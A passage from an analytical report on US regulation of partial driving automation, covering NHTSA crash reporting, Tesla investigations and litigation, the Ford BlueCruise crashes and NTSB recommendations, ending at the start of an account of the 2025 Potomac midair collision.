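NHTSA received reports of 510 of the 956 crashes through its *Standing General Order*, a crash-reporting order that it issued in June 2021 and has since amended three times. The NTSB had asked for similar reporting in 2017, in recommendation H-17-40, but it also wanted makers to report the miles people drove with automation on, which the order does not require.

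NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. A maker must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds and the crash had one of four results:

- somebody died
- somebody went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

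The maker has five days after learning of the crash to report it. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order is due to last until April 2028. According to Mondaq, NHTSA has announced that it would propose making the order permanent.

Before the amendment, makers had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies usually contacted the agency about a notable crash straight away anyway. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, gave a broader reason in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), saying the changes would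 let makers of automated vehicles develop faster.

The longer deadline probably does little harm. The more important change for partial automation is that makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed away, although makers of more automated cars still do. If a Level 2 car leaves the road and hits a barrier hard enough to need towing, NHTSA may never hear of it unless an airbag deploys or someone is hurt. Over half of the 467 crashes in the Autopilot case involved a loss of traction or an accidental override. These crashes typically ended with the car leaving its lane or the road and rarely injured anyone, so some crashes of this type will presumably disappear from the data.

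### The redacted reports

NHTSA publishes the reports, but the order lets companies claim confidentiality for the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. When a company withholds these, a reader can learn that a Tesla with driver assistance on was in a fatal crash at a certain place and speed, but not what the system did or whether Tesla meant it to work there.

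*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two such reports that the news site Electrek had matched to public accounts. In October 2025, a Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and another stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla blacked out all three fields but confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance had been on.

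Christopher Hart had warned of this danger in his 2017 statement on the Williston crash, objecting to systems that stop a car in a traffic lane if the driver does not respond. Such a system may have stopped the cars in Florida and Arizona, but the redactions prevent outsiders from finding out.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reports from Tesla for July 2026, the most it had filed for one month, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal, and Tesla redacted the same fields in each report. In one, a Model 3 turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, and three people died. The count may have risen because the software became more dangerous or because people drove more miles with it on. The mileage data that the NTSB had asked for in H-17-40 would help distinguish the two.

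The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information under the Freedom of Information Act. Tesla argued, according to The Drive, that competitors could use the data to assess how well its hardware and software worked. A federal judge largely agreed in 2026. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that NHTSA could withhold the narratives and version data but had not shown that releasing the operational design domain field would cause harm. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) describes a separate case in September 2025, in which another judge upheld NHTSA's decision to withhold commercial information obtained from Tesla.

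The domain field is the one most relevant to H-17-41. If it were public for every crash, anyone could count how many happened on roads where Tesla did not intend the system to work. Tesla has a commercial interest in keeping the narratives confidential, because they may reveal how its software makes decisions, but it is harder to see what a competitor would learn from a yes or no in the domain field. Tesla still redacted that field in the July 2026 reports, which it filed after the ruling.

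Although NHTSA has stronger powers than the NTSB, it discloses less about individual crashes. It can fine a company for withholding a crash report, but it keeps the most informative parts of these reports from the public. The NTSB investigates very few crashes, but it publishes the logs, interviews and technical analysis from its investigations.

### Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is also a Level 2 system. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could cause a crash.

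In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reported crashes in sun glare, dust and similar conditions. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021, so the system depends on cameras. It is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026, the agency moved the case to an *engineering analysis*, the last stage before it seeks a recall or closes the case. The investigation by then covered 3,203,754 cars, up from 2.4 million.

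NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more for examination. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not warn that the cameras were impaired until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

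Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. On 28 June, Tesla started work on an update to the warning system. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in how it stored and labelled data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting.

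NHTSA said in a companion paper with the same title that the compulsory crash reports prompted the investigation. Without those reports, a dozen or so scattered crashes in fog and glare might never have come to anyone's attention as a group. The NTSB could have subpoenaed the data on any one of them, but only after hearing of the crash and deciding it was worth investigating.

A second investigation, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华社, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026), NHTSA had 58 reports of cars running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road and similar behaviour. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. In such cases, the driver has to notice that the car is about to break the law and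 stop it, often within a second or two.

NHTSA's investigations do not always lead to a recall. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old inquiry into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, having found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA usually decides within a year of starting an engineering analysis. The Autopilot analysis took 18 months to produce a recall, so a decision on Full Self-Driving in poor visibility may not come until 2027.

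### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

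Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla in federal court. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot should have alerted him to the danger and that Tesla had designed it negligently.

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

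The jury divided fault much as the NTSB did in its probable causes for the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, which listed the drivers first and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Being named as a contributing factor in an NTSB report costs a company nothing directly, but being found a third at fault in this case would cost Tesla $243 million if the judgment survives.

Implementing H-17-41 would probably have prevented this crash. Tesla now says Autosteer was intended for controlled-access highways, which do not have stop signs, so software that limited it to those roads would not have been steering McGee's car. He might have been more careful with his phone if he had been steering. Implementing H-17-42 is less certain to have helped, because a monitoring system might not have warned him in the few seconds he spent looking down.

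Evidence from the car was hard to obtain even in a lawsuit. The Washington Post reported that data from the crash were missing and that the plaintiffs' lawyers believed the data would expose shortcomings in Autopilot. The lawyers turned to a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and was confident he could find the data. Few families could count on finding someone with that skill, and relying on one is a poor substitute for a public investigator who can require a maker to hand over and explain a recording.

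Tesla appealed, and the case was before a federal appeals court in July 2026. That month Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a brief supporting Tesla, joined by the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they said was Florida's legal limit. The cut would leave Tesla owing about $172 million. They also argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. A bill in the Florida legislature to restrict the liability of companies that make driving automation stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

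Damages can put pressure on a company in a way that recommendations cannot, but they come late and do not specify what the company should change. The jury decided more than six years after the crash. Tesla could respond to the verdict by redesigning Autopilot, settling future cases quietly or lobbying for a lower limit on damages.

### California and the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make or sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a company's licence for misleading advertising. In 2022 it brought a case against Tesla, arguing that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" would lead customers to believe the cars could drive themselves, regardless of the small print.

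In 2025 an administrative law judge agreed with the DMV about the marketing and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the decision with changes in December 2025. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before a sales suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and did not suspend the company's sales.

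Tesla had by then renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) linked that change to complaints from experts and regulators that the old name misled drivers.

The state took more than three years to reach a decision, but Tesla complied within about two months once it faced a ban on sales in a large market. This is the clearest example here of a threat producing the exact change an authority wanted. The change was also easy, because Tesla could alter its marketing without modifying the cars. A new name may not affect the habits of drivers who have owned their cars for years.

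The NTSB never made a recommendation about the names. Hart had worried in 2017 that the public might misunderstand "Autopilot", but neither that year's recommendations nor those of 2020 mentioned it. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and that rivals generally used more cautious words such as "assist". The agency did not make Tesla change the name as part of the recall.

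### Whether the NTSB prepared the ground

One reading of these events is that the NTSB identified the problems and authorities with more power eventually acted on them. A good deal supports this reading. In recommendation H-20-2, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for unreasonable risk, 18 months before NHTSA opened an investigation that did so. NHTSA's eventual findings about hands on the wheel, driver engagement and unsuitable roads also match those the NTSB published in 2017.

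NHTSA did not mention the NTSB in its 2022 explanation for extending the investigation, in its closing summary or in the longer analysis it published in 2024. The chronology in Tesla's recall notice also omits the NTSB's recommendations, because it starts with the opening of NHTSA's investigation in August 2021.

This silence is only weak evidence that the NTSB had no influence. NHTSA wrote that its staff had reviewed publications on partial automation, and they are unlikely to have skipped the best-known government reports on Autopilot crashes. The agency also had little reason to draw attention to a critic whose advice it had rejected in writing.

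The timing better supports the other reading, that NHTSA would have acted anyway. In June 2020 it told the board it had seen no reason to open a defect investigation. Six of the ten crashes that remained on its list from the opening of the case in 2021 happened after that reply. Any regulator would have found it hard to ignore a series of Teslas hitting police cars and fire trucks, even if the NTSB had never written about Autopilot. The presidency also changed hands in January 2021, and within seven months NHTSA had ordered makers to report crashes and opened the investigation.

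NHTSA also found problems that the NTSB had not described. More than half of the crashes behind the recall involved slippery roads or accidental overrides, neither of which featured in the four Tesla crashes that the NTSB had investigated. NHTSA discovered those patterns by collecting hundreds of cases, which the NTSB is not set up to do.

The verdict and the California case probably depended even less on the board. The Benavides family had reason to sue whatever the NTSB thought of Autopilot, and the DMV was enforcing a law on advertising. The recommendations may still have been useful to people suing Tesla. Punitive damages usually depend on what a company knew, and Tesla had received a public letter about this exact weakness almost 19 months before the Key Largo crash. The rule against using an NTSB report in a suit over the crash it describes would not obviously stop a family from citing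 a letter about an earlier crash.

On balance, the NTSB seems to have had little effect on when NHTSA acted, and perhaps some effect on what it looked for. The content of the recall supports the view that the NTSB had little influence. NHTSA had the power to seek the restriction in H-17-41, crashes on unsuitable roads in its own data, and Tesla's written statement of where Autosteer was meant to work. Yet it accepted a remedy that left drivers free to use Autosteer elsewhere.

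## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and the missing crash data

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode drove into stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. BlueCruise already had both of the safeguards that the NTSB had been urging on Tesla since 2017. It allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways, and a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. The board had never sent Ford its recommendations for these safeguards, H-17-41 and H-17-42, because Ford sold no cars with partial automation in 2017. Ford was a party to both crash investigations, and the board adopted a joint report on 31 March 2026.

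### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. BlueCruise was holding his Ford at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the centre lane, and the Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph. According to the NTSB, neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

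The Ford's driver had plenty of time to react. The road was straight, lit and almost empty, and the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. Its tail or brake lights were probably on. A woman who came up behind the Honda shortly before he did changed lanes and avoided it. The Ford's driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

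Investigators never learned why the Honda had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. They also could not tell whether the Ford's driver had been using a second phone, which had an internet-based number. Google, which owned the number, had not supplied any records by the time of the report, despite several subpoenas during the two-year investigation.

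### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise was holding her Ford at 71 to 72 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, again without braking or steering first. The Elantra driver was getting out of his car and the Prius driver was standing beside it, and both men died.

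The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. The monitoring camera had taken one picture of her, two seconds before impact. Her eyes were open and facing forward, and her left hand was around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. According to phone records, she was not calling or texting, but investigators did not have the phone and could not check whether she was using an app.

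She had less time than the driver in San Antonio. Because the road curved, the Elantra would have been in view for only about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with nearly 8 at the speed limit. A car ahead of her, which swerved around the stopped vehicles, may have hidden them for part of that time. The board thought an attentive driver at 45 mph could probably have at least begun to avoid them.

The car's sensors detected the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current radar-and-camera system to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at such a speed. The cruise control would not have slowed the car either, because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

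Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed to match, could have reduced the car's speed. But drivers can use BlueCruise without it, or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. Even with the feature on, the car could still have entered the roadworks at 65 mph under the most permissive setting.

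The board attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation screen, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. She also relied too heavily on the automation and misused it. The board listed her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

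Neither statement mentions driver monitoring, which the board had named as a contributing factor at Mountain View. The omission is a little surprising, because the board went on to find serious weaknesses in Ford's monitoring and to recommend that Ford redesign it.

In May 2024, NHTSA addressed part of the braking problem by issuing a standard that most new cars must meet from September 2029. Their emergency braking will have to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least begin to brake at up to 90 mph, by day and night. The NTSB estimated that a car that started to brake 146 feet from the Honda would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to research on rear-end crashes, the risk of a serious or fatal injury is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The standard does not guarantee that result, because it does not specify how early or how hard a car must brake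 above 62 mph. The NTSB had recommended tests at realistic speeds in 2015 (H-15-4), and NHTSA's own research in 2020 indicated that they were feasible.

### Two ways of counting glances

The monitoring camera in the San Antonio car recorded where the driver was looking in the five seconds before the crash. These data make it possible to compare Ford's rule for detecting distraction with a stricter one.

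Ford's system started a timer when the driver looked away from the road and gave an alert at five seconds. Any look at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset the timer. Under the current rating protocol of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, a system should alert the driver after more than three seconds of looking away without a break. It should also give an alert when separate glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets this count.

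| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Length (seconds) | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. Ford's timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds, so the car gave no alert, and its software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. Euro NCAP's three-second limit would not have triggered an alert for these glances either.

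Whether he reached the 10-second limit depends on where he looked before the final four seconds. The car had also been sending Ford a log of its alerts, which shows that it warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning came after he had looked away continuously for either 5 or 8 seconds (the log does not distinguish the two). The NTSB added these looks to the final four seconds and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total is too high because most of the look before the first warning happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. He looked away for between 10 and 13 of the last 30 seconds, which is still enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit.

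Whether the count would have survived until then depends on whether he ever watched the road for two seconds straight, which no record shows:

- If he never did, the two long looks alone would have added up to 10 seconds by the second warning, so Euro NCAP's rule would have called for an alert at least eight seconds before impact.
- If he did so only between the two long looks, the total would have been somewhere around 9 to 12 seconds at impact, and an alert would have come late or not at all.
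- If he did so after the second warning, only the last four seconds would have counted, and neither rule would have called for an alert.

The first or second possibility seems more likely than the third, because only three seconds passed between the second warning and the start of the camera's recording. So the stricter rule would probably have caught a pattern that Ford's timer was bound to miss. Its three-second limit would also have warned him during the second long look, 10 to 13 seconds before the crash, whereas Ford's chime came 8 seconds before it.

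However, an earlier or additional warning might not have saved anyone. When Ford's chime sounded, the Honda was in plain view almost 900 feet ahead. The driver must have glanced up, because the warnings stopped, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera wrongly recorded the driver as watching the road, with high confidence, for all of the last five seconds before the crash. In November 2024, NTSB investigators and Ford staff reproduced her position in a parked Mach-E in Dearborn, Michigan. A volunteer looked at a phone he was holding at the top of the steering wheel, and the software classified him as looking at the windscreen, whichever way up he held the phone. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see what was between the wheel and the windscreen. The test involved only one person, who was three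 inches taller than the driver, but it reproduced the error consistently. Euro NCAP's protocol includes detecting a phone in that position.

These crashes help test the 2017 recommendations. If Tesla had followed them all, it might have built something like BlueCruise, and a driver could still have looked at a screen or a phone for most of the last half minute before a crash. Limiting the system to highways did not prevent these crashes, both of which happened on highways. Still, the NTSB considered Ford's combination of camera and steering torque better than torque alone, and two crashes cannot show how many others the camera prevented.

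### What the cars recorded

Police in both cities removed the Ford's airbag control module and read it themselves. The module stores basic crash data governed by a federal regulation, Part 563. It had recorded the car's speed, braking and steering for the last five seconds before the crash and showed that emergency braking was switched on, but it contained nothing about BlueCruise.

That information was in two other modules, which the NTSB removed from the cars. Only Ford could retrieve and decrypt the data, and it needed a special tool from the supplier for the camera module. It could not recover all of the data. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

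| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds and one photograph | Last 5 seconds and one photograph |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds and some very small images |
| Continuous driving data sent to Ford | Ended 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Log of gaze changes and alerts sent to Ford | Ended 6 seconds before the crash | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |
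| Whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on | Never recorded, by design | Never recorded, by design |

Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the BlueCruise module in San Antonio from saving its data. But the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so it still had some power, and the investigators never found out why the data wasn't saved. Without that data, nobody knows whether the car's sensors detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, investigators had only two seconds of data, too little to determine when the car ahead had swerved out of the lane and therefore how long the driver had a clear view of the Elantra.

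In 2024, Congress gave the board the power to demand recorded information from a maker. That power could not have filled these gaps, because Ford had cooperated and the missing data did not exist.

The crash data may be missing partly because of how carmakers buy these systems. In *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* (2026), Levin quoted Sammy Omari, Ford's head of driver assistance, as saying that when a system is assembled from several suppliers' modules, as the current BlueCruise is, the carmaker usually has "very limited access to the actual data". Omari was explaining why Ford had developed its next version in-house, but limited access also makes it harder for a carmaker to help investigators.

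After a Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, by contrast, investigators could soon tell from the car's data whether Autopilot was responsible. A Model 3 had driven into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the board's finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

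This finding helped Tesla and suggests that makers have their own reasons to want good records. If a car records nothing about its automation, its maker can't show that the system was off or that the driver had overridden it. Ford's airbag modules also recorded accelerator use, and they showed that neither driver had touched the pedal. If a driver had pressed it, the modules could not have shown which system the driver was overriding. Tesla's data has not always been so easy to get, as the Key Largo lawsuit showed.

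### Crashes that the maker never hears about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The board had heard about that crash from a Pennsylvania police officer who wanted to know whether it had any experience with BlueCruise. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

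The Philadelphia car's automatic emergency system began dialling for help two seconds after the impact, though the call took about seven minutes to go through and may have reached a centre in New Jersey. Ford had a record of the call, but the data included nothing about BlueCruise, and Ford had not set up any of its data programmes to look for crashes it had to report.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation, and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all makers. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from the cars themselves. Tesla drivers may use automation more, and on more kinds of road, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in crashes. Yet more than half of new cars from nine other large makers have the necessary equipment, and the NTSB concluded that crashes are likely going unreported.

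The order therefore makes a company that collects good data look more dangerous than one that does not. It also makes crash rates hard to calculate. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that Ford's customers had passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn. Ford can measure how far people drive with BlueCruise, but it has no dependable way to count their crashes.

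### How the 2017 data recommendations ended

The NTSB foresaw the recording problem after the Williston crash and made three recommendations about data to the Department of Transportation and NHTSA (H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40). By 2020 it had graded the responses to all three as unacceptable.

In 2022 NHTSA proposed changes to Part 563, and the board urged it to include automation. The final rule, published in December 2024, lengthened the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two to ten times a second, but added nothing about automation. The department's autumn 2024 list of planned rules included a first step towards recording data on partial automation, but NHTSA cancelled that plan in 2025.

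The European Union had required such records for years by then. According to the NTSB, the rule requires new models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to record the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. It covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which together amount to partial automation, though the rule does not use that term. A maker that sells cars in both Europe and the United States must therefore already record this data in its European cars, even if it omits it from its American ones. This weakens any argument that the recording is technically impractical, although it does not settle whether the benefit justifies the cost.

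The board closed all three recommendations on 31 March 2026, eight and a half years after issuing them, with the grade "Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded". "Superseded" means that a new recommendation, H-26-3, has replaced them. In it, the board asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that cars with partial automation record when the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The report already lists H-26-3 as "Open, Unacceptable Response", a grade that must have carried over from the earlier recommendations, since NHTSA had not yet had a chance to answer.

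The new version is more practical than the old ones. It names the regulation to change and lists the data, whereas H-17-37 left the department to work out a definition first. It could also make access easier, because police can already read the airbag module without the maker's help. But the board dropped one of its most useful requests, the mileage reports in H-17-40, and none of the 2026 recommendations mentions mileage.

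### How the 2020 monitoring recommendations ended

The board asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop driver-monitoring standards (H-20-3 and H-20-7) and asked NHTSA to make them compulsory (H-20-4). Six years later, neither the standards nor the requirement existed. At a meeting in July 2025, NHTSA told NTSB staff that SAE had shown little interest in taking part and that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop standards alone. NHTSA presented early results of its research that November.

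The NTSB closed its recommendation to SAE as "Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". It closed both of its recommendations to NHTSA as "Closed, Acceptable Action/Superseded", because the agency was continuing its research. That classification is generous, particularly for H-20-4, since NHTSA had made nothing compulsory. Measuring the NTSB's influence by the number of acceptable closures would count both as successes.

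The older request to carmakers, H-17-42, was still open for all six recipients in March 2026, more than eight years after the board sent it. The board rated five of the responses acceptable and one, evidently Tesla's, unacceptable, but it did not consider the work finished at any of the six.

Europe also moved faster on driver monitoring. Since 2024 the EU has required new models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether or not the automation is on, and since July 2026 the rule has covered all new cars. Euro NCAP goes further, but its limits are conditions for a top rating, so a maker can ignore them and accept fewer stars. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private research body, began rating partial automation in 2024. Its tests include whether a system detects a driver holding a phone and whether a weight on the steering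 wheel can defeat it.

### The 2026 recommendations

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for designing partial automation, including top speeds, use of other safety systems at the same time, and ways to keep drivers engaged |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new cars with partial automation to notify their maker of crashes that it must report |
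| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require these cars to record data about the automation |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and gives timely alerts |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and set speed tolerances that suit the system and the road |

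H-26-4 and H-26-5 are much more specific than H-17-42. A tester could check whether a car adds up short glances. But the board set no numerical limits, so Ford could comply with a limit looser than Euro NCAP's. Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so Ford could follow them in full without changing cars already on the road.

The board asked for guidelines in H-26-1 because it doubted that monitoring alone could keep drivers attentive. It cited research on steering systems that share control with the driver, which hold the lane less precisely but keep the driver more involved. It also cited a 2024 Insurance Institute study, which found that Nissans and BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study does not show that partial automation makes crashes more likely, and its results may not hold for current systems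 because the cars dated from 2013 to 2019. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy told the board's public meeting that she does not use lane-centring in her own Subaru because she knows she would get distracted.

The board also repeated H-22-22, its request that NHTSA require alcohol detection in new cars. A 2021 law had also required the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, to issue such a rule by November 2024. NHTSA published a preliminary notice in January 2024, received more than 18,000 comments, and expected to finish analysing them in November 2026. It had set no date for a rule. The board concluded that the missed deadline continued to expose the public to danger, but it has no power to enforce deadlines, including those set by Congress.

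### The replies

On the day of the meeting, Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. In a fuller version of the statement, in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". In San Antonio, the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda, and police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, but a reader of Ford's statement could easily conclude that both Ford drivers had been drinking.

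Ford's spokesperson also told WardsAuto that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise. This is largely fair, since the system mostly did what Ford designed it to do, although a module that fails to save crash data might count as an equipment failure. But the board criticized the design, finding that Ford let drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, set the cruise control 20 mph over the limit and drive hands-free through roadworks. Shepardson reports that Homendy said the crashes would have happened even with the updated version of BlueCruise.

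NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and noted that it had three pending investigations of BlueCruise. The investigations may matter more to Ford than the recommendations, because NHTSA can order a recall.

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, a period that ended on 13 July. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to meet that deadline, but not Ford. None of the three appears to have announced a formal reply. In its letter to Ford, the board stated that it makes every reply public and treats one marked confidential as no response, which might discourage a company facing lawsuits from replying.

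In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which will switch between motorways and take exits by itself while the driver supervises. It will first appear in an electric pickup due on sale in autumn 2027. Levin described new chips, new software and better access to driving data, but no changes to driver monitoring. H-26-5 covers new vehicles, so the pickup will be an early chance to see whether Ford has acted on the recommendation.

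## The 2025 midair collision near Washington

The NTSB might expect more success in aviation than it has had with cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers in it, whereas NHTSA doesn't approve cars in advance. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it can change how aircraft move around an airport without involving manufacturers. After a 2025 collision in Washington, it closed a dangerous helicopter route within weeks. But for years before the collision, it had refused to require a warning system that might have prevented it.

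### The collision

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died, 64 of them on the jet. PSA Airlines was flying the jet from Wichita, Kansas, as American Airlines flight 5342.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. The jet had been heading for a different runway until the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which pilots take responsibility for avoiding an aircraft they can see. The jet was then 6.5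 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had not positively identified it.

Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the key words. The helicopter was also above the route's maximum altitude, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be. Even at the right height, helicopters on the route had just 75 feet between them and the jet's path, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

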